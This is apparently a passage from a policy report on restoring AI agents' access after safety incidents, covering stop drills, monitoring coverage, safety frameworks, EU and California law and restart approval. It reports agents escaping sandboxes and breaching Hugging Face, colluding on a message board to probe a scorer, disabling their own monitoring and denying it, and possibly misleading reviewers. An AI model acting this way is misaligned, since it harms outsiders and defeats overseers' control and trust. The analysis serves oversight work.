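| Decide | About 2 hours 27 minutes, together with stopping | Within 30 minutes, for the most severe alerts |
| Stop | Included above | Within 35 seconds |

The whole response took up to 2 hours and 45 minutes, and deciding and stopping took almost 90% of that time. With the same detection and alert times, a 30-minute decision and a 35-second stop would have cut the total to about 49 minutes.

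The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which OpenAI says led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". People who expect a dangerous run to stop by itself may assume that one that continues has been cleared. The failure therefore probably also delayed the decision to end the run, which someone eventually had to do by hand.

Detection was also less consistent than you would expect from the 15 minutes. When OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Sometimes this was because the monitor took a useless reply as evidence that the model hadn't reached the internet. OpenAI had set a separate traffic detector to ignore the environment where this run took place.

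Little harm followed, because the model was only trying to answer a research question and got mostly unhelpful replies. Zinner points out that the published summary of OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The summary doesn't cover what would happen after detection. The full document may, but the incident suggests nobody had adequately tested that step.

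### Testing the stop before access returns

Before restoring a permission, a team should therefore test the stop in the environment where the agent will work. The team can run a harmless program that imitates the forbidden behaviour, without telling the people on call, and time all four steps. It should run some of these drills at night or at a weekend. In others, it should disable the automatic stop to see whether people notice and know how to stop the run by hand.

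The drill results are used to update the loss estimates that set the schedule. With September's response time, the faulty release in the earlier example would cost about $34,000 instead of $3,000. If a drill takes that long, the agent isn't ready for the live product, regardless of its own test results.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the stop works. By the rule of three, 30 successes in a row are compatible with a stop that fails almost one time in ten. Automated drills take little effort, so the team can run one every day and continue after access returns.

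OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes the central system behind the 35-second stop. The system tracks every research workload that generates model output. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the monitor sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI hopes to make the stop immediate.

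If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. In September, by contrast, the run carried on when the stop failed. Failing closed means that one fault can halt a great deal of legitimate research, but it also makes a broken stop impossible to overlook.

Programs the agent has started or queued can still run after the model's output is stopped, so the team also has to freeze the sandbox, cancel queued jobs and revoke credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The narrower options are useful because people hesitate to shut down everything.

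Stopping the coding agent halfway through a database change may also leave the live product worse off than letting it finish. The drills should include such cases, and the release process should be able to finish or reverse a half-made change without the agent.

### When to withdraw access again

The team should write down its conditions for withdrawal before it restores anything, because people will depend on the agent afterwards. A breach is the easiest condition to apply. If the coding agent downloads one unreviewed package, the team immediately withdraws the permission, along with any others that would let the agent do the same thing, and investigates later.

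Near misses, which are forbidden attempts that a barrier stopped or that failed by luck, are harder to interpret. One blocked request may mean only that the agent misread an address, so the team needs to know the normal rate. Suppose the agent usually makes two blocked requests a week. If these occur independently, six or more will occur by chance in about one week out of 60, so six is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate triples, this trigger has a 55% chance of going off in the first week and an 80% chance within two. A serious attempt, such as trying to use somebody else's password, should count as a trigger by itself. The team should also investigate a sudden drop to zero, because the monitor may have stopped working.

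Loss of monitoring coverage should suspend a permission even if the agent has done nothing wrong, because the team can no longer tell whether the agent is misusing it. Coverage can be lost through an outage, a careless setting like the one that excluded September's environment, or the agent's own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. To detect lost coverage, the team can send a known bad event through the monitor every few minutes and have the gateway suspend the permission if no alert arrives. The agent must not be able to edit the monitor or send these test events itself.

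*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators check, among other things, whether a developer's monitors cover every internal use of its agents, would detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and can themselves be trusted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that are starting to assess its safeguards and monitoring.

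The last condition is a new modification, which the schedule already covers. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that teams should also review which tools an agent may use, and whether its task should continue, each time it acquires new abilities during a long task. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports Alabi's view that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the July test. Following his advice for every small change would be exhausting, but it makes sense when the agent gains access to more systems. If the coding agent finds a working password for the live product, the team should suspend the session even if the agent hasn't used it.

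### False alarms and missed harm

A team that withdraws access this readily will sometimes do so over a false alert. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a pause, the cost of the harm it might prevent and the chance that the alert is real. If a pause costs $200 in lost work and prevents $10,000 of damage when the alert is real, pausing saves money on average whenever that chance is above 2%.

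Even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and the detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 sessions, of which nine are bad. If pausing a session costs $200 and each bad session would do $10,000 of damage, pausing all 109 costs about $21,800 and prevents $90,000 of damage. That is clearly worthwhile, even though about 100 users will have a legitimate complaint.

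People who see mostly false alarms eventually start dismissing real ones, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did. It is usually better to make pauses less disruptive than to make the detector less sensitive. The harness can save the session so that a false alarm delays the work by only minutes, or the gateway can withhold only the suspicious tool while the agent continues its other work. After a real alert, the agent still needs a new session.

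These sums leave out the bad sessions that the detector misses, and there may be many of them. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed for the test, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none, so its average detection rate in a single trial was somewhere between 23% and 47%. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 but not with the 20. For those 20, the first of the four times lasts until somebody notices the attack in another way.

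The test appeared in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and Anthropic may have improved its monitoring since. But in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's August report had led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of that report.

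In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for its replacement, and the team should plant new test cases whenever the model changes. Monitoring is still a good reason to return permissions whose failures are slow and reversible, such as writing files in a sandbox, but a poor reason to let the coding agent delete live data. A backup that the agent can't reach would protect that data more than a better monitor would.

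## What safety frameworks and laws require after a change

So far the coding agent's team has had to write its own rules for repeating tests, widening access and withdrawing it. It might find some of these rules in the law or in the safety policies that AI developers publish, often called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with such a policy. In an early edition, METR compared three of the policies and found that they typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

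Existing frameworks and laws treat three kinds of change after deployment quite differently. The developer might retrain the coding agent, making it less careful but no more capable. It might also give the same model a new tool, or return the internet access it withdrew when the agent shipped an unreviewed package.

### Google's rule for later versions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. It centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Google assesses each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company.

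Before releasing a later version of a model, Google decides whether the changes are a "substantial modification" that needs another full assessment. They qualify only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares checkpoints from completed post-training runs (training that follows the main run) with the last version it fully assessed. It looks at their origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run a lightweight version of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

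This rule sensibly avoids repeating expensive tests after every small update. But it doesn't require a new assessment when a version has become less careful without becoming more capable, because that version doesn't meet the first condition. For instance, the misalignment that GPT-4o developed after training on insecure code would not have shown up as a gain on a general benchmark.

Google addresses tools mainly through testing. It considers a model's affordances when it identifies risks, and tries to test the model with the supporting software that people are likely to build around it. This works fairly well for assessing capability, because a model that can't carry out an attack even with good tools probably won't manage it once somebody adds a browser. It is less useful for assessing behaviour, because a model that was already able to misuse a tool may start doing so only after retraining.

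The framework also requires less for internal use. For misuse risks, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally. For the risks of misalignment and of AI that speeds up AI research, it also requires them for "high-risk internal deployment". A coding agent that works only on company projects may or may not qualify as high-risk.

One provision does take behaviour into account. Version 3.1 added a lower set of "tracked capability levels", including one for stealth and situational awareness. Google can accept the risk from a model at that level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. An incident would affect this judgement, but the rules for later model versions and for accepting risk set no condition for returning a tool that Google has withdrawn.

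### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Some of these thresholds take a model's tools into account. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a "tool-augmented model", and a model can reach the biological one if someone can connect it to equipment that completes the production of a dangerous biological agent. The framework also covers AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Adding a tool can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same.

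In its framework, OpenAI classifies the ability to work for a long time without direction as a "research category", meaning it doesn't think it understands the threat well enough yet to set thresholds for it. OpenAI must still report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model is at High or above in one of the main areas. OpenAI also warned in the framework, in April 2025, that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's agents did get past their sandboxes in July 2026.

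OpenAI's framework has something like a restart condition. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's August pause on Astra let activities continue if they met its stricter security requirements. That fits the framework only if those requirements were the Critical standard OpenAI had to specify. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the same framework, the first of its models to reach that level.

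But a model can cause a serious incident long before it triggers this rule. The framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that. A developer also has to know how capable its model is before it can apply a rule based on capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not running monitoring on it.

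In August OpenAI said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and announced a revision to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It intends to involve outside organisations. A rule on restoring access would fit naturally in such a revision.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU. It uses a much lower threshold for severe harm: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two days after agents gained internet access through the internal package service.

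Under this framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. It must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined, for example by further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, or a serious incident. Every six months it also checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Between full assessments it may run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

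This is much closer to what the coding agent's team needs, because connecting the agent to the live product would be a new integration. But the update rule applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and the framework as a whole covers models that OpenAI has released, plus only some internal risks. The research models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

OpenAI commits to finding the root cause, scope and impact of incidents, and then to longer-term solutions. It "may" also hold a retrospective. The framework doesn't require a diagnosis before work resumes, so the failed restart of 7 July would not obviously have violated it. OpenAI's later *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misbehaviour. Publishing incidents helps other developers write tests, but deciding when a model gets its tools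 back is a separate matter.

### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have the most precise trigger for testing of any of these texts. From October 2024, Anthropic had to test a model comprehensively if it outperformed the last tested model on automated tests in risky subjects by a margin equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also had to run these comprehensive tests once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. According to the policy's summary, quoted by METR, capability thresholds determine when Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards.

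Under any test for substantial change, a developer can make twenty small updates without any one of them being large enough to count. If each improves a score by 2%, the total gain is about 49%. The six-month limit addressed this problem, and Google's rule avoids it by comparing each checkpoint with the last version that Google fully assessed instead of with the previous checkpoint.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. These reports can cover behaviour as well as capability, and the August report had a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. But periodic reports are poorly suited to deciding when to restore access. Anthropic's own pause and restart in the summer took about six weeks, so both could have fallen between two reports. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic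 couldn't put in place immediately, earlier versions of the policy required interim restrictions until it could. Like OpenAI's Critical threshold, this condition depends on how capable the model is, so it wouldn't apply to the coding agent.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The guidelines OpenAI published during its September pause come closer to a restart rule, because they call for a safety case before a developer starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular context. The context matters when a developer returns tools to a model, because an argument for training the model offline does not cover training it with internet access.

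华尔街见闻 gives a detailed account of the guidelines. Their technical part has three components:

- **Alignment training:** Automated and human reviewers check the training data, and staff adjust the graders that score the model. Agents look for flawed practice environments and repair them, so that the model can't earn high scores by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
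- **Containment:** The developer secures both the sandboxes and the infrastructure that hosts them with several layers of protection, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores records of everything agents do in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** The monitor should catch as much of the known misbehaviour as possible. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and the affected run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

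The operational part adds checks on the argument. A colleague writes a "dissent report" covering any flaws in the safety case and an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident response. Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer follows a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

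According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a developer should also be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, for example where it generated training data or graded another model's answers. If the coding agent's old version had written test cases or rated the new version's work, withdrawing its permissions would not undo that influence. Tracing it is slow unless the developer has kept good records from the start.

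The last part of the guidelines covers serious incidents. Researchers investigate the cause with experiments, such as removing one suspected ingredient from training or repeatedly generating new responses from the same point. Staff receive regular updates and can ask for the raw records and for samples from the misaligned model. The developer notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its findings and improvements once the investigation ends.

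These guidelines would have caught several mistakes from the summer. The message board discovered in June would arguably have invalidated a safety case that relied on separate sandboxes, and so paused every run that shared the package service. But OpenAI describes how a run stops in much more detail than how it restarts. Presumably the training team has to repair the safety case and resubmit it for review, but the guidelines don't require anything like a replay test or a minimum period at a smaller scale, and they don't set an order for restoring access. They also cover training, so they would not apply to a finished agent that gets its internet access back. OpenAI describes them as initial guidelines and is working on a framework to codify them.

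### The EU's code and its compute test

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, and must update the report when the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. OpenAI's update rule follows this provision, but the Code gives a fuller list of examples, including near misses, serious incidents, and material changes to a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as those from further post-training or access to additional tools. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before putting the change on the market. So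 in principle the Code covers both the less careful model and the new tool.

A company can skip the six-monthly update for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. Roughly, the new model must meet three conditions. It must create no materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. And it must have no known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

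The benchmark condition is again about capability, but the last condition is broader. Suppose a company assessed a model without internet access and now wants to connect it. The two versions have the same weights and scores but different affordances, so the company can't claim the exception if internet access could foreseeably increase the risk. After an incident, the company also couldn't easily use an earlier version of the model as the reference, because the reference must be one whose risks the company has good reason to consider acceptable.

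The Code also comes closest to an explicit rule for restoration. If the risks from a model are not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The company then adds safeguards as needed and identifies and analyses the risks again. It can proceed only if it decides they are acceptable. This rule concerns large-scale harm from a whole model, so it would rarely apply to a company that took away one agent's package downloads.

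A different rule decides who has these duties when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, the limit is a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the law presumes systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the result counts as the same model and the developer's existing duties continue.

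Fine-tuning almost never comes close to this limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.8 × 10⁶), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is less than a millionth of the limit, yet 6,000 examples were enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. The Commission chose the test to decide which companies carry a provider's duties, and a clear number is useful for that, but the test would be nearly worthless for judging whether a change is dangerous.

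### California's duty to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other later modifications count towards the total. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, before or when it deploys the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report.

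The California law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google's rule for later versions defines the term by capability. OpenAI presents its governance framework as its framework under the California law, but the document never uses the phrase. Its closest equivalent is the update rule OpenAI wrote for the EU, which is broader than Google's because it includes new integrations and incidents. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

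"Deploy" in this law means making a model available to someone outside the company, so returning a tool to an internal agent doesn't require a public report. Large developers must separately describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. None of these requirements sets a condition for resuming the activity that caused the incident.

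Neither law is likely to affect the coding agent's developer much. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model with modest computing power stays far below the EU's limit, and California's law mainly concerns companies that train frontier models. The safety frameworks bind only the companies that publish them.

### How much the texts cover restoration

| Text | Retraining | New tools or more autonomy | Restoring withdrawn access |
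|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | New assessment if capability rises enough to put the earlier justification in doubt | Part of testing, but no separate trigger | No condition in the rules for later versions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered if it could take the model past a threshold | Covered if the change in deployment is significant | Only at the Critical level, where safeguards must come first |
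| OpenAI's governance framework | Report update if the justification no longer holds | Covered if new integrations increase risk | An incident can prompt an update, but sets no condition for return |
| Anthropic's policy | Periodic risk reports | Covered as far as the reports discuss them | Only where a model's capability requires stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Safety case for every frontier RL run | Part of the argument about containment | Affected runs pause, but there is no specific test for resuming |
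| EU Code | Report update, including for changed propensities | Covered, with additional tools as an example | New assessment after a model's risks become unacceptable |
| California's law | Report on substantially modified models | The developer decides what counts | No condition |

These texts generally focus more on capability and first release than on restoration. The EU Code is a partial exception because it covers propensities and tools and requires a new assessment before a company proceeds. OpenAI's guidelines are another because they apply to runs that have already started. But none of the texts explains how a developer should return a particular tool after an incident, or requires the developer to show that the old version of the model fails in a reconstruction of the incident and the new version doesn't.

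Safety frameworks can reasonably focus on the period before a powerful model's first release, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes and that is the obvious time for a check. A framework that regulated every permission would be too long to follow. Companies can also be stricter than their own policies. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version that had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The concern was unauthorised behaviour, which a test of capability alone would have missed.

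The defence is weaker after the summer of 2026 because the largest incident followed a restart. Beaumont also quotes OpenAI's condition for resuming training after the September escape, "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition doesn't specify what evidence would justify the confidence. A short, useful rule could require a developer that withdraws access after a serious incident to write down, before restoring any of it, the suspected cause, the test that the repaired system must pass and the first limited step in restoring access.

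### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulation has a more developed way to handle repeated changes. A company that sells a medical device in the US often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may need it again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who want to retrain it regularly. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, in which a maker sets out future changes and how it will test them. If the maker follows the plan, it can make those changes without asking the FDA again.

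The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes a limited set of specific changes. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, performance tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. The device must keep its intended use.

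A 2019 FDA discussion paper shows what an agreed plan for changes covers, using the example of software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If retraining achieves this in the agreed tests, the maker can release the new version. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker can't simply advertise that ability, even though it is an improvement, because the plan didn't include it.

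For the coding agent, somebody outside the team would approve a plan like this one before the next round of training:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Monthly fine-tuning on reviewed code from three internal projects; compression in the same format; edits to the style guide |
| Changes not covered | New tools or addresses, further RL, a different monitor, and any repair after an incident |
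| Tests | The incident replay, 300 varied sandbox tasks and 60 package tasks, all on the compressed file; some tasks new each month |
| Pass marks | No unsafe action or package request; no significant increase in blocked requests; coding performance no worse than the current version's |
| Release | One project for a week, then all three; a new approval record for each version |
| If a test fails | The current version stays in service, and the team can't simply retrain and try the same tasks again |

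The new version would still go back to stage 1 of the schedule and repeat its tests, because its weights have changed. If each of the 360 tasks takes ten minutes and 20 run at a time, the tests take three hours. The plan spares the team a monthly argument over which tests to run and what counts as a pass while people are waiting for the agent. The team also sets its standards before it sees the results, which would have settled the choice between Doctronic's 91% and 97% agreement rates.

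The EU's AI Act similarly does not count changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release as substantial modifications if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

The comparison with medical devices works best for routine updates. The intensive-care software produces one kind of output, and doctors can establish afterwards whether the patient was unstable. A coding agent does open-ended work, and retraining can change behaviour that nobody thought to include in the protocol. Fine-tuning on code can affect how a model behaves far outside coding, so a plan that lists three sets of tests is weaker than it looks. Unlike a medical alarm, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. The plan therefore needs new held-out tasks each month, and it should lapse if the monitor finds a kind of misbehaviour that the tests don't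 cover.

An incident is harder to plan for because the team can't describe a repair before it knows what went wrong. The team can still agree beforehand on who will investigate, which limited permission will come back first, and that the old version must fail when the incident is replayed. The repair itself will still need a new decision.

The FDA also decides on approval without needing the product to ship. If the coding agent's developer approves its own plan, the developer can lower a pass mark as soon as the agent misses it.

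## Who decides that access may return, and on what proof

Even if the coding agent's team has an approval record, good test results and a working stop mechanism, somebody still has to sign off on restoring access. Who has the authority to restore a permission is a separate question from what evidence that person needs to see, though people often conflate the two. The question of evidence is about the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is unclear.

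OpenAI has changed who bears the burden of proof but still makes the decision itself. In June the burden fell in effect on anyone who wanted to stop the ExploitGym run. The later 30-minute rule puts it on anyone who wants work to continue after a severe alert. Conversely, a regulator may have full authority over a product and still let people use it until somebody proves it dangerous, which is roughly how the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying between its two crashes.

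### The developer decides

The developer currently decides whether access returns. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. That process was built for deploying capable models. For incidents, OpenAI relies on response teams and a separate plan, and its governance framework does not specify who approves a restart. Consulting outside experts is optional. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not say who that would be.

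Outsiders helped with the summer's investigation, but that gave them much less power than a vote on what happened next would have. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that external advisers were helping and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the work.

A company can sensibly set different rules for stopping an agent and restarting it. A mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work, so anyone on call should be able to order one. Restarting should need more people because a mistake there can do far more harm. For the coding agent, two signatures might be enough if one comes from someone who isn't waiting for the agent's work and whom the project's manager can't overrule. The engineer who made the repair should present the evidence but not judge it. A small company may have to borrow the second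 signer from another team, with the drawback that this person will know less about the agent.

### Learning from limited use

OpenAI's July account of its long-running model offers a strong argument against waiting for complete evidence before returning access. The model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and staff discovered this because a limited group was using it under monitoring. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, some of the evidence a developer is waiting for can only come from letting people use the model. More testing may not help, because developers can't write tests for failures that nobody has thought of.

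This is a strong argument for some access, but it helps much less in deciding which access, or how soon. Even in OpenAI's own example, the lesson came from a model that escaped its sandbox and published material the company couldn't take back. The package-service restart of 7 July was also informative, but Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, bore the consequences.

Limited use is therefore a good way to learn only if the limits hold, somebody is watching, and the people exposed to a failure have accepted the risk. OpenAI's first restart came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The second didn't, because the limits failed within a day and the company's reasoning monitors weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI also replayed earlier failures to gather evidence before the first restart, so its position is better read as an argument for small steps than as an argument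 against requiring proof.

### Containment as engineering

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees these failures as ordinary engineering problems. Zinner quotes his September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in which Huang said a company should find the cause, fix it and improve its process so the failure doesn't happen again. He was "fairly certain" that the labs would consider the problems solvable.

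There are good reasons for this view. The causes in 2026 included a badly configured network, a vulnerable package service, an alarm set to ignore the wrong environment and a stop that had no effect. Engineers can fix all of those without a theory of misalignment, and a repaired barrier protects people whatever the model's reasons are. Huang also wants labs to spend far more on checking. He said that 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia works on design and 80 percent on verification, while the labs have roughly the reverse. If a lab with 80 people on design and 20 on verification kept its designers and adopted a 20:80 split, it would need 400 people in total, 320 of them on verification.

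OpenAI found a cause and fixed it on 5 and 6 July, but the agents then looked for another weak point, which a crack in a bridge doesn't do after a repair. An engineer can still handle this by assuming that the agents will try to break out, but "fixed" then means only that a determined search has found no other way out yet.

OpenAI treated its September escape as more than a containment failure. According to Zinner, it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run, even though the scoring rule had already correctly penalised the behaviour. It also published much more specific plans for the network than for the failed stop, about which it said only that it was addressing the gaps.

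Huang's rule for a lab that has lost control is "Don't ship products until they're in control." The model that drove the Hugging Face breach was never a product, so the rule would not have covered it. He welcomes outside auditors, but as he describes it, the lab would still decide whether it could contain its own experiments. Huang also has a financial interest in better testing, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and he wouldn't be surprised if such testing raised the computing power needed to develop a model tenfold.

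### The burden on the developer

In a September video essay, Klein argued that labs should have to show that self-improving AI is safe before they work on it. He was discussing only that kind of research, but Zinner applies the same demand to restarts. It fits them rather well, because the developer has the logs, the model and the money to run tests, while a company like Hugging Face has none of these and may suffer the damage. An incident also removes any benefit of the doubt the system had.

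This rule, applied strictly, would have prevented the restart of 7 July, because OpenAI had no evidence that the agents would leave the rebuilt package service alone. A few days' delay would have done little harm compared with what followed.

It is less clear that the rule would have prevented the escape of 20 September. OpenAI had written a safety case for that run, so it had accepted the burden of proof and believed it had met it. The rule does little good if the developer also judges whether its own proof is sufficient.

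Klein's demand also needs a standard. If "safe" means that no serious failure is possible, no model would ever get a tool back, because clean runs can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. It would be more workable to require the developer to show something specific, such as that a sandbox withstands attack by the strongest available models, or that staff can halt a run before it does permanent damage. Modest evidence should be enough for letting a model write files in a disposable sandbox. Klein's demand seems about right for internet access after a breach, because the people at risk are outsiders and nobody can undo what the agent sends out.

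On this reading, Klein disagrees with OpenAI and Huang less than it first appears. A developer could accept the burden of proof, repair its barriers as Huang suggests and collect evidence through small steps as OpenAI suggests, but it would still be the only judge of its own work.

### Who pays for a mistake

It matters who decides because a developer bears most of the cost of waiting but only part of the cost of a bad restart. Suppose waiting another month would cost the developer $20 million, and restarting now would add a 1% chance of $4 billion in damage. The expected damage is $40 million, so waiting is better overall. But if the developer expects to pay only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, and restarting appears to save it $10 million. Even honest people who want to resume will tend to find the evidence good enough a little sooner than they should.

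Delay still has drawbacks. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research. The paused workloads included safety and alignment work, so the pause held up some of the research that could have shown when to end it. Stopping a test of dangerous capabilities also leaves the developer knowing less about what its models can do. And a careful developer that waits loses ground to any careless competitor that keeps going.

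An outside approver would tend to wait too long to restore access, because it would be blamed for a bad restart but would lose nothing from an unnecessary delay. Publishing the conditions for approval in advance would help with both this bias and the opposite one, approving too soon, since conditions are harder to change once everybody has seen them.

### What outside reviewers have seen

The best-documented outside review of these incidents is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the Hugging Face breach. The three reviewers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from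 OpenAI.

The reviewers had good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they talked to nine of its researchers in some depth. For the first two visits, though, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To check it, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and they revised their report substantially. The review would have been much weaker if it had ended after the planned two days.

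They also couldn't run the main model behind the attack, so they couldn't replay the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the breach. They caught Sol making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Many already had an answer but believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's later honeypot offered models a planted copy of the answer. That is a sensible test, but if Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, a closer test of the repair would have offered a forbidden look at the scorer.

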